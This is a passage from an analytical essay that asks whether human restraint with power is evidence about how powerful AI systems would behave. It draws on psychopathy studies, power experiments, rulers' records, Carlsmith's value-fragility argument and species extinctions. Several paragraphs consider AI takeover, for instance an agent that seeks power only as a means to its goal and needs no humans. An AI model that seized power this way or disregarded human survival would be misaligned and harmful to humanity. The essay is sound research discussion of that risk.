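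Psychopathic traits do not seem to help people gain power very much. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), Landay, Harms and Credé combined 92 samples and found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective as leaders. In *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), Babiak, Neumann and Hare assessed 203 managers and professionals whom their companies had chosen for development programmes. About 4% scored above the usual threshold for psychopathy, several times the rate in the general population, but this was only eight people. Colleagues rated higher scorers as better communicators but worse performers.

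Tens of millions of adults probably have weak social motives, but hardly any of them try to take control of a country. Many hold jobs and stay out of prison. Something besides sympathy and pride must be restraining them, which is evidence against social motives as a full explanation of human restraint. Social motives may still be important, since the causes of restraint can overlap.

Fear of punishment makes the test harder to interpret. A callous accountant may never embezzle simply because he expects the auditors to catch him, so his honesty would reflect his limited power. But some psychopathic people also seem to have less fear. In *A Study of Anxiety in the Sociopathic Personality* (1957), David Lykken had people learn a sequence of lever presses in which certain wrong choices gave an electric shock. Those who best fitted the clinical description of sociopathy learned the sequence about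 as well as others but were worse at avoiding the shocks. When someone with both traits commits a crime, we can't easily tell whether weak sympathy or weak fear was responsible.

Other people's social motives also limit what a callous person can do. He needs followers to seize power, and many of those he approaches will refuse out of loyalty, conscience or disgust. A cleaner test would need capable planners with little sympathy, normal self-control and no one able to stop them, but there are few such people to study.

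### Are human values similar enough?

Social motives might stop people from hurting one another and still leave them wanting very different worlds. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks how much these differences would matter if someone could reshape everything. He begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost everything humans care about may still be worth almost nothing if one important value is missing. For example, an agent that cared about pleasure but had no notion of boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever.

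This claim rests on a version of Goodhart's law called extremal Goodhart. Two ways of ranking outcomes can agree in familiar cases but disagree in extreme ones, and powerful optimisation tends to produce extreme cases. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. You can take either the red or the green train between two stations in the San Francisco area, but if you stay on, the red one goes to Richmond and the green one to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, most moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but taken to extremes they would create very different worlds.

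A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose three friends judge a life by how much pleasure (p) and variety (v) it contains:

- Ana's score is √(p × v).
- Ben's score is p^0.6 × v^0.4.
- Carla's score is 0.6p + 0.4v.

In ordinary lives, pleasure and variety come in roughly equal amounts. All three friends give a score of 5 to a life with 5 units of each. They give a life with 6 units of pleasure and 4 of variety scores of 4.9, 5.1 and 5.2, so they would rarely disagree much. Now suppose one of them gets to divide 1,000 units between pleasure and variety for everyone.

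| Who decides | Pleasure | Variety | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Ben | 600 | 400 | 490 |
| Carla | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Ana loses very little under Ben's choice and everything under Carla's. Carla values variety, but she accepts pleasure as a complete substitute for it and values pleasure slightly more. Nobody would have noticed this while the friends were choosing between ordinary lives.

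Carlsmith applies the argument to real people. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of a perfect experience, or a happy life in a simulation, two outcomes that Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless. Classical and negative utilitarians think in very similar ways, but classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care above all about preventing suffering and might prefer an empty universe. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so their goals conflict even when they share an idea of a good life.

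One hopeful answer is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet properly defended. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which can correct them, but it is less clear what would correct someone's values. If small differences in values are disastrous and reflection does not remove them, each person should fear power in the hands of anyone else, and even of their own future self, who might have slightly different values after reading a book or falling in love.

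Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than a universe full of paperclips. But the argument makes it hard to claim both that humans are safe simply because they share values and that an AI system with slightly different values would be disastrous. Anyone who claims both has to explain why the differences between people's values are small enough to be safe, or why nobody will optimise hard enough for those differences to matter.

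People's selfish wants may also have a limit, leaving the remaining resources for aims that others share. In the example, if Carla got no further benefit from pleasure beyond 600 units, she would spend the other 400 on variety, and Ana would score 490 instead of 0. Carlsmith points out that if such limits help with humans, AI developers might try to give their systems similar ones. In that case, bounded wants would prevent the disaster, and shared values alone would not have been enough.

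### How close is close enough?

Grace argues that human values form a region rather than a single point. People probably disagree even after careful reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI system whose values fell inside this region would be no worse, on average, than some other human deciding the future. Its values would only need to be close enough to the right ones, though nobody knows how close that is.

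She also thinks Yudkowsky's examples show the wrong kind of error. They leave out a whole component of human values, which is like drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might do that, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. Their mistakes are mostly slight variations, and she finds it hard to think of a slight variation in values that would be catastrophic.

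The example of the three friends suggests that she is partly right. Ben's values differ slightly from Ana's, and a world he designed would suit her very well. But Carla's values also look close to Ana's in every ordinary case, and she doesn't leave anything out. Whether a small difference is harmless depends on how it affects choices far outside ordinary experience, and we have seen little of how people or AI systems choose there.

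Grace describes a larger region of values that incentives can keep in line with what most people want. Even very evil people usually don't do anything very objectionable, because doing so would not be in their interests. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable creatures, such as advanced AI systems. Her point about incentives fits the evidence on psychopathy, since some callous people probably behave well for this reason.

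One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that the fear of other people's values would also count against ordinary population growth. If adding powerful agents with different values made everyone else worse off, each newcomer would harm the people already alive by reducing their share of the world's power. Yet the commenter doubted that a world of 800 million people would be better to live in than a world of 8 billion. More people bring more trade, specialisation and invention, so each person can have a smaller share of the world's power and still be able to do more.

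Another reader replied that Carlsmith's argument concerns someone who could rearrange whole galaxies, not ordinary neighbours. In everyday life, people's concerns overlap a great deal. Hardly anyone, for example, wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Most people also care about one another to some extent, and this reader thought the result would be terrible if 90% of the population were sociopaths. The first reader answered that even completely selfish people would usually obey the law and trade honestly because cheating tends to leave them worse off, just as Adam Smith's baker sells bread for his own benefit.

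But the selfish baker behaves well because his customers can go elsewhere and the police can arrest him. Newcomers to a growing population are, on average, no stronger than the people already there, so they face the same pressures. Population growth is therefore good evidence that people with different values can live together when none of them is strong enough to ignore the rest, but it is very little evidence of how a baker would behave if he owned all the bread and controlled the police.

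## What people do when their power is no longer limited

People may look restrained only because trying to seize power is too risky. Rivals fight back, courts send people to prison, and nearly everyone depends on others for food, work and protection. A man who wants to own every painting in the world and cares about nobody would still buy most of his paintings rather than steal them, because going to prison would stop him from collecting more. If most people are like him, their good behaviour should end when these constraints are removed.

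### The ring of Gyges

In the second book of the *Republic*, Plato has his brother Glaucon argue that people behave justly only because they have to. Glaucon tells of a shepherd in Lydia who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would steal, sleep with anyone they liked, and kill or free whomever they wished. He adds that if someone left the ring unused, his neighbours would praise him in public but privately think him an idiot.

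Glaucon wants Socrates to prove him wrong. Socrates eventually answers that a man who abuses the ring becomes a slave to his appetites, while a man who leaves it alone stays in control of himself and is happy. That is a reason to refuse the ring, but Glaucon claims that people wouldn't refuse it.

Researchers can test a small version of this claim. In a common experiment, people roll a die in private and get more money for reporting a higher number, so nobody can tell whether a particular person lied. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this general kind, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, whereas they would have given up nothing if Glaucon were right about everyone.

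The sums were small, however, and a ring of invisibility removes only the risk of detection. A guard could still have stabbed the shepherd by accident, and the shepherd needed the queen's help to kill the king. Rulers are in nearly the opposite position, because many people know what they do but few can punish them.

### Experiments that give people power

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company. Half of them could raise or cut the workers' pay and transfer them to other jobs, while the other half could only use persuasion. According to MacLellan's summary in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), the supervisors with these powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also gave the workers lower ratings and were more likely to attribute the workers'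 efforts to outside causes such as pay. Only 35% wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79% of the other supervisors.

With 14 students in each group, those percentages represent about five and 11 people. Offering a raise also isn't corrupt when it's part of a manager's job. More worryingly, the students with power thought less of the people they supervised.

In the first experiment of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly made 162 Swiss students leaders and had them decide how much real money other students in the room would earn. A leader with one follower could keep the default payments, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option, in which the leader gained 150 points and the followers lost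 180 in total. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that enriched the leader but left the group poorer.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do and announced the answers. Only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. Of these leaders, 72 chosen at random gained two extra followers after the fifth decision and the very selfish option after the tenth. The rest kept one follower and three options.

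Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47% of those with little power never chose a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. If we assume that nobody behaves better with more power, about 53% of these leaders would choose a selfish option at least once even with little power, 27% would avoid selfish options only while they had little power, and 19% would avoid them either way. So lack of power restrained some of these people, but something else restrained others, at least at these stakes.

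It is less clear that power changed anyone's values, because having more power also made the selfish choice more attractive. With one follower, that choice took 60 points from one person, but with three followers it took only 20 from each. The fourth option then tripled the leader's possible gain, and most of the increase in selfishness came at that point. The estimated chance that a leader in the high-power group chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20% at the start, 25% with extra followers and 39% with the fourth option.

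Bendahan and colleagues explain the increase by supposing that power makes breaking a norm less painful. In their model, the pain is proportional to the size of the breach, so a leader whose feelings had not changed would not be tempted by a bigger gain if the breach grew in proportion. But part of the pain may be the same however large the breach is. Suppose a leader dislikes breaking the rule at all as much as she would dislike losing 100 points. With the same values, she would refuse a gain of 50 and accept a gain of 150.

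### Does good character help?

Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty made selfish choices less often at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of more power. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) later investigated whether narcissism, particularly the feeling of being entitled to exploit others, links power to corruption in people with high testosterone.

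In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues found that a strong moral identity gave more protection against selfish uses of power. Moral identity is roughly how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. They measured it in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. In the experiment, about 100 students wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day, then took between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took around 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a strong moral identity took about 5.5 points and those with a weak one took about 7.4.

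If so, dividing Bendahan's leaders into three groups leaves out a fourth group, people who behave better with more power. But remembering having power is different from having it, and a couple of points are a small temptation.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the same two kinds of power as Bendahan and colleagues. They found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way. That looks more like a change in the person than a response to stronger incentives, although people also adjust their principles to excuse what they already want to do.

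Foulk and colleagues found similar evidence in the workplace. They compared days when an exercise had made employees feel powerful with other days. On the powerful days, employees reported that they had been more abusive to their co-workers, but also that others had been ruder to them. Both results are self-reported, so feeling powerful may have changed how employees saw the day as well as how they behaved.

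The kind of power seems to matter too. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) describes three studies in Poland and the United States in which power over others was associated with aggression and exploitation, while control over one's own life was associated with less of both. Most people who want power seem to want it for autonomy, so they may want the less harmful kind.

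### How well the findings replicate

The results of research on power are mixed. MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's experiment and asked experts in the field, but found none. In his own pilot study, supervisors used institutional powers in only two of 28 attempts to influence a worker. Twenty-eight attempts are far too few to refute Kipnis, but the result doesn't support him either. MacLellan also wondered whether business students are unusually selfish, and cited an experiment in which nurses cooperated more than business and economics students did. The same doubt applies to Bendahan's leaders, who came from a business school.

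The best-known demonstration that power corrupts has held up less well. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and ended the experiment after six days because of the guards' cruelty. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) used the archives to show that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and what results they hoped for. The guards' behaviour is therefore evidence about obedience as much as about power.

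Another famous result was that standing in an expansive "power pose" for a few minutes raises testosterone and makes people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people, about five times as many as in the original. The poses made people feel more powerful but had no effect on their hormones or choices. Many other studies also produce only a feeling of power, often by asking people to remember or imagine having it, and participants may guess what the researchers expect. Experiments with real money and random assignment are more convincing, but they give people at most a few minutes of power over a few strangers' earnings.

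### The record of rulers

Rulers have had far more power for far longer. The American political scientist R. J. Rummel used the word "democide" for a government's intentional killing of unarmed people. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that democide killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. He concluded that governments kill more as their power becomes more absolute. He found that democide depended mainly on how totalitarian a government was, and secondly on its involvement in war or rebellion. Ethnic diversity, economic development and education explained little once he took these into account.

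Rummel arrived at his totals by collecting published estimates and choosing a figure within their range, so bad estimates could distort them. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Tomislav Dulić (2004) argued that Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia relied on unreliable sources and greatly overstated the number of deaths. Rummel later raised his worldwide total to 262 million, largely because he decided to count the famine under Mao Zedong as intentional and increased his figure for colonial rule. The total depends a great deal on such judgements.

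The link between unchecked government and mass killing doesn't depend on Rummel's totals. Barbara Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, studied 126 internal wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder followed in 35 of them, and it was about three and a half times more likely under autocracies than under democracies. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong (2004) found that repression fell only above a fairly high level of democracy, with no clear difference below it, so a parliament that cannot remove a ruler may not restrain him much.

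These comparisons cannot fully separate the effects of power from those of danger, because governments that face rebellion often both remove checks on their power and kill civilians. The same numbers are also evidence against the simplest form of Glaucon's claim. Unchecked power makes atrocities more likely, but even among countries in severe crisis, most did not have a genocide, and many dictators have never ordered a mass killing.

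Personality may explain some of the difference. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020) argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao combined psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and a readiness to manipulate others, traits they call malevolent. They think people with these traits are especially likely to seek power and to rise in chaotic times, and that one of them could do permanent damage with advanced technology. Psychopathic traits only slightly improve people's chances of becoming leaders in ordinary organisations, but callousness may be a greater advantage in a revolution than in a company.

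This idea is hard to test on dead dictators, since much of the evidence for their malevolence comes from the crimes it is supposed to explain. Stalin's policies also required thousands of officials, and it seems unlikely that all of them were sadists.

### Rulers who stopped

Some rulers have given up enormous power. The Roman general Sulla captured Rome, had many of his enemies killed, ruled as dictator and then resigned. The emperor Diocletian retired in 305. He is said to have responded to calls for his return by praising the vegetables he was growing. George Washington gave up command of a victorious army in 1783 and left the presidency after two terms.

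The three men seem to have had different reasons. Sulla had already destroyed his opponents and rewritten the constitution, so he may simply have had what he wanted. Diocletian was ill. Washington cared a great deal about his reputation, and giving up power made him more admired than keeping it could have. His case fits Byrnes's theory that people are restrained by the imagined approval of those they admire, but it also fits the explanation that his wants were modest, since he was rich and wanted to go home to his large estate.

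Three famous examples cannot show how common this is. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Mila Versteeg and colleagues, 2020) found that about a third of presidents since 2000 who reached the end of their permitted time in office tried to stay longer. Many of those who left faced courts, parties and voters who would have resisted an attempt to stay, so we cannot tell how many would have left if nobody had been able to stop them from staying.

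### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not use them to take over the world, or even to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Some people wanted it to try, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament. He suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

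American power was less overwhelming in this case than it seems, which makes it a weaker example of restraint. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. In May 1949, an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people, but concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. In the terms of the worked example, a seizure of power was still far too unlikely to succeed.

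Weakness probably wasn't the only reason. Many Americans would have been horrified by an unprovoked nuclear attack, and most wanted their soldiers home. But the United States had recently destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so its leaders were willing to use the bomb on cities in some circumstances. The monopoly shows that a government can leave a temporary advantage largely unused, but not what the same government would have done with 1,000 bombs, a certain victory and no risk of retaliation.

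### Change, revelation and selection

If powerful people do behave worse on average, power may have changed them or revealed what they wanted all along. Or people who already wanted to exploit others may have been the ones who sought power and got it. MPR News' *Why power entices the wrong kind of people* (2022) describes *Corruptible*, a book in which the political scientist Brian Klaas asks which of these is to blame for bad leaders.

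The argument from human restraint depends partly on why powerful people behave badly. If power changes people, ordinary people's restraint is genuine but may not last once they gain power. If power reveals what people were already like, much of that restraint came only from lacking the power to do more. If bad people are more likely to seek power, the crimes of rulers are weak evidence about a woman who runs one shoe shop and never wanted to run a country.

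Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed an evolutionary reason why power might change people. An ancestor who used high status to take more mates and feed his own children better would have left more descendants. But few people would have supported him if he had announced this plan, and people are not perfect liars. Evolution could therefore have favoured young men who sincerely believed that the old leaders were corrupt and that the tribe needed new ones. Once in charge, such a man would enjoy power more than he had expected and start to think he deserved its rewards, without ever having planned to betray anyone.

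Yudkowsky once noticed a small version of this in himself. While writing his own account of a reporter's unfair article about him, he realised that he could make the reporter look bad without giving him a chance to answer. He felt a rush of pleasure at the thought, recognised it, and resisted it. He concluded that power can corrupt ordinary people and that the temptation can be resisted.

The theory fits the many despots who kept large harems, but it fits others badly, such as Stalin, who used his nearly unlimited power mostly to destroy supposed enemies and gain more power, not to live in luxury or father many children. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal, without a powerful chief whose position a young rebel could take. And some of Bendahan's leaders may have merely responded to better opportunities, which requires no special instinct for corruption.

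In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky says he thinks a well-designed AI system would not become corrupt by itself, because corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation. He may be right about the pleasure of dominating others, but an agent that seeks power only as a means to its goal can do harm without changing.

*Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) says that power usually creates a sense of entitlement, but that its consequences are not always predictably negative. One explanation is that power frees people to act on the traits they already have. In a review described in Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self*, the psychologist Melissa Williams identified personality, individualism, values and desire for power as four kinds of traits that can guide a leader's conduct. The results on moral identity support this explanation, since the same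 feeling of power seemed to make some students greedier and others more generous.

In Belgium, King Leopold II was a constitutional monarch who had to work with an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, and his agents there used forced labour, mutilation and killing to extract rubber and ivory. His conduct in Belgium was therefore poor evidence of what he would do without a parliament. The lack of checks on his power may not explain the whole difference, because he also seems to have cared much less about Africans than about Belgians.

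**Selection.** Pikulina and Tergiman found that a substantial fraction of people would accept lower earnings to have power over a stranger. In their game, which *Allure of Power* (2025) builds on, a player can pay a fee to choose a stranger's earnings, anywhere from $0 to $16.30, but gains no money from this power. If people who are more willing to pay for power are also more willing to misuse it, those who compete hardest for high office will be more likely than average to misuse power.

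Even a moderate tendency of this kind can have a large effect. acotra, in *Does power corrupt?*, suspects that selection is the more robust pattern, and points out that it gives good people nearly the opposite advice. If power corrupts, they should avoid it, but if corrupt people tend to get it, good people should try to get it first. A reader replied that people don't know themselves well enough to follow this advice safely. Someone might think that she has only a 10% chance of being the sort of person who would misuse power. If that sort of person is five times as likely to succeed in getting it, the chance that she will misuse it, given that she succeeds, is

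(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 36%.

If that sort of person is nine times as likely to succeed, the chance is 50%.

Selection cannot explain the results of experiments that assign power at random, such as Bendahan's. Hereditary monarchs are a rougher test outside the laboratory, since they don't have to compete for the throne in the usual way. Some, such as Ivan the Terrible, were extremely cruel, so tyranny evidently doesn't require ambition. Others left most of the work to their ministers. But growing up as a future king is unusual, so the behavior of monarchs doesn't show how a bus driver would act if he suddenly became one.

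All three explanations are probably partly true, and they can reinforce one another. An ambitious man may be more likely to win power, find he can now do what he always wanted, and become more callous as he gets used to being powerful.

### Nobody has ruled alone

Every ruler has been constrained by other people. In the 16th century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and gets the rest from the people he oppresses. Even Stalin needed policemen, and farmers to feed them. Milan Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two thirds of them in coups. Every ruler has also had foreign rivals, because nobody has ever controlled all of humanity.

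The record therefore cannot show what a completely secure person would do, and it could mislead us in either direction. Dependence on others may have prevented rulers from doing worse. But fear of losing power may also have caused some of their worst crimes, since a dictator who expects a coup has a reason to kill anyone who might lead it. Someone with nothing to fear would not have that reason, and if they had even a slight wish to help others, they could do an enormous amount of good while giving up almost nothing. But a ruler who kills out of hatred would have one less reason to stop.

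### Oppression and extinction

Even the worst rulers have wanted some people to stay alive. The shepherd in Glaucon's story used his ring to win a queen and a kingdom, and neither would have been worth much in an empty country. Tyrants need farmers, soldiers and tax collectors, and many also want admirers, heirs or a place in history. Under the Khmer Rouge, perhaps a fifth or more of Cambodia's people died in less than four years, but the regime depended on the survivors to grow rice.

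Being useful has not always protected people. The Nazis murdered millions of Jews during a war in which Germany was desperately short of workers. But the Nazis still wanted a world populated by people they considered their own. The history of rulers is strong evidence that humans with great power may enslave or murder others on a vast scale, but it contains no example of a ruler who tried to kill everyone.

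A tyrant would need people less if machines could farm, fight and collect taxes for him, though he might still want company or admiration. An agent that neither needed people nor wanted their company or admiration would lack these reasons to keep anybody alive, however modest its goal.

A few people do seem to have wanted far more destruction than any practical aim required. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader prophesied an apocalyptic war, recruited scientists and tried to make biological and chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. The cult had money, expertise and few scruples, and its failure to make better weapons was the main limit on the number of deaths.

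## Humanity, states and companies as agents

No ruler has tried to kill everyone, but humans have wiped out many other species, almost always without meaning to. A hunter who kills a mammoth to feed her family this winter has a goal that is limited in quantity, time and reach. Her descendants may have hunted with the same goal for thousands of years, until no mammoths were left.

The argument from human restraint treats individual people as the agents, but Grace gives a reason to doubt that they are the right unit. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power much more to other people's knowledge and cooperation than to his own intelligence. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John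 von Neumann among them. If large groups hold most human power, we should also ask whether those groups are restrained.

### Humanity's effect on other species

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the carbon in each major group of living things. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates the live weight of mammals in more detail.

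| Mammals | Carbon, in million tonnes (Bar-On and colleagues) | Live weight, in million tonnes (Greenspoon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 390 |
| Livestock | 100 | 630 |
| Wild mammals | 7 | 60 (20 on land, 40 at sea) |

Wild mammals make up about 4% of the total by the first estimate and 6% by the second. The figures for wild animals are uncertain. Critics using another method estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, a figure that Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, reject as unreasonably high. Even at that figure, humans and their livestock would outweigh wild land mammals by more than 18 to 1.

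Much of this change is recent. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals in the 1850s weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

Weight is only a rough guide to control, since termites weigh about as much as humans but do not control the planet. Humans have also changed what other species have to live on. Bar-On and colleagues report that the total mass of plants has fallen by about half since before civilisation. They warn that prehuman figures for animals are very hard to estimate, a warning that journalists and campaigners have mostly ignored, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*.

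Humans probably began driving large animals extinct long before they farmed. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, counted 177 species of large mammal that disappeared worldwide or from a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. Losses were lightest in sub-Saharan Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, and heaviest where modern humans were the first human species to arrive. Differences in climate change explained little of this pattern. The largest animals had the highest extinction rates. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, found that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survived, and they also blame humans.

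Not everyone thinks humans caused the extinctions. *Destructive by nature* cites two recent studies that used sophisticated models and reached opposite conclusions, one attributing the extinctions to humans and the other to the climate. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks* calls the evidence from South America inconclusive, and that continent lost the most species in Sandom's count. The evidence that humans caused extinctions is clearer on islands. The moa, a group of giant flightless birds, had lived in New Zealand for millions of years and vanished within about two centuries of the first people settling there.

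Hunters could have done this without noticing. Large animals breed slowly, so killing slightly more than are born is enough. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 1% a year falls to about 100 in 460 years, but it falls by less than a fifth over one hunter's 20-year career.

### How modest aims add up

A hypothetical island has a million hectares of land and 10,000 households. Each household wants a ten-hectare farm and would turn down an eleventh hectare. In 9,900 households, parents have just enough children to replace themselves. The other 100 belong to families that like having children, and their number grows by 2% a year. Each new household also wants ten hectares.

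| Year | Steady households | Growing households | Land in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 724 | 11% |
| 200 | 9,900 | 5,248 | 15% |
| 300 | 9,900 | 38,023 | 48% |
| 344 | 9,900 | 90,100 | 100% |

Nobody on the island has ever wanted more than ten hectares, yet the island eventually fills up. A year later, the growing families have about 1,800 new households that can only settle on other people's farms. A visitor who interviewed every farmer in year 100 would have found only modest people and might have concluded that most of the island would stay wild.

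At that point the steady families need guards, and once their neighbours are armed, the growing families need guards too. Each side may want a force only slightly stronger than the other's, so the competition could go on indefinitely, as it can with rank.

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates two problems that this example combines. An arms race leaves everyone worse off than if they had all stopped, so everyone has a reason to agree to stop, even if the agreement is hard to enforce. Competition can also favour some values over others, and then the winners have no reason to agree to stop. His extreme case is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. It would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and anyone who wanted to do something with that galaxy couldn't copy the agent without destroying what they wanted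 to use.

The growing families are much nicer than locusts, but they also come to dominate by spreading. By year 344 they make up 90% of the population, so the typical islander now wants a big family. The steady families could keep up only by having more children than they want.

The steady families might still keep their own farms if a few guards behind a wall can hold off a crowd, though they would end up as a small minority. The animals on the other 90% of the island would have no such protection. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence would be easier than attack in space, in which case modest agents could hold what they had.

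### Creatures too weak to resist

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in "Of Justice", a section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argued that justice exists only because it is useful to society. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would need rules about property. He also imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. In his view, humanity would require us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us, and they could not own anything we wanted to take.

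Hume thought this was plainly our position towards animals. He added that superiority over the people he called "barbarous Indians" had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in the same position, and to abandon both justice and humanity. When limits on its power no longer restrain the stronger side, only its social motives can.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a long-standing law against killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori with guns arrived by ship. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, held a council and decided to keep their law. The Māori killed around 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only about 100 were left. Unlike Hume's creatures, the Moriori could have fought, but the Māori treated them much as he would have predicted.

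A country can conquer territory even if few of its people have large ambitions. From 1862 the Homestead Act offered American settlers 160 acres each, roughly the amount that one family could farm. About 1.6 million claims succeeded, covering around a tenth of the country. Native Americans had lost much of that land through war or forced treaties. A family that wanted one farm could not have taken it from the Lakota by itself, but the army and the government took the land, and the family could feel that it had harmed nobody.

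An empire can grow without an overall plan, because each governor wants a safe border and each expansion brings new neighbours to guard against. The historian J. R. Seeley wrote in 1883 that Britain seemed to have acquired its empire "in a fit of absence of mind", although many officials and investors did plan conquests.

### Evidence that expansion can stop

**Birth rates.** Humans have had fewer children as they became richer, whereas the growing families would have had more. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world average at about 2.25 births per woman, down from roughly five in the 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, the level that keeps a population steady, and South Korea was at 0.72 in 2023. The UN expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline.

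Falling birth rates are the best evidence that people's bounded wants can limit what humanity does as a whole, because few of the parents who stopped at one or two children were forced to. The decline may not last. The Amish, a North American religious group who have large families and keep most of their children in the faith, have grown from about 5,000 people in the early 20th century to around 400,000. If such groups keep growing, they will eventually outnumber everyone else. In the past, many children of large, devout families have left and adopted the habits of the majority, and more such departures would slow the growth. Even a smaller population can use more resources if each person uses more.

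Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's wolves have increased by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s and its bison by more than 16,000%, as people have become more willing to live near large animals. Wolves cannot vote, pay or retaliate, so fear of them doesn't explain this willingness. An international ban on commercial whaling that took effect in 1986 has also helped whales, though *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* estimates that the total mass of marine mammals is still about 70% lower than in the 1850s.

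These recoveries are real, but they came late and mostly in rich countries, where people give up relatively little by leaving room for wolves. Whalers had already killed most of the profitable whales before the ban. Svenning and colleagues calculate that about 47% of living mammal species weighing at least 10 kg are threatened.

**Abolition.** Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that this campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years. A powerful state gave up a profitable way of exploiting weaker people and paid to make others do the same. Fear of revolts in British colonies would not explain why British sailors chased Brazilian slave ships, although the revolution in Haiti and the 1831 revolt in Jamaica had shown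 that enslaved people could make slavery dangerous for owners. Moral restraint stopped this one kind of exploitation, but Britain went on conquering territory in Asia and Africa for the rest of the century.

### The argument from companies

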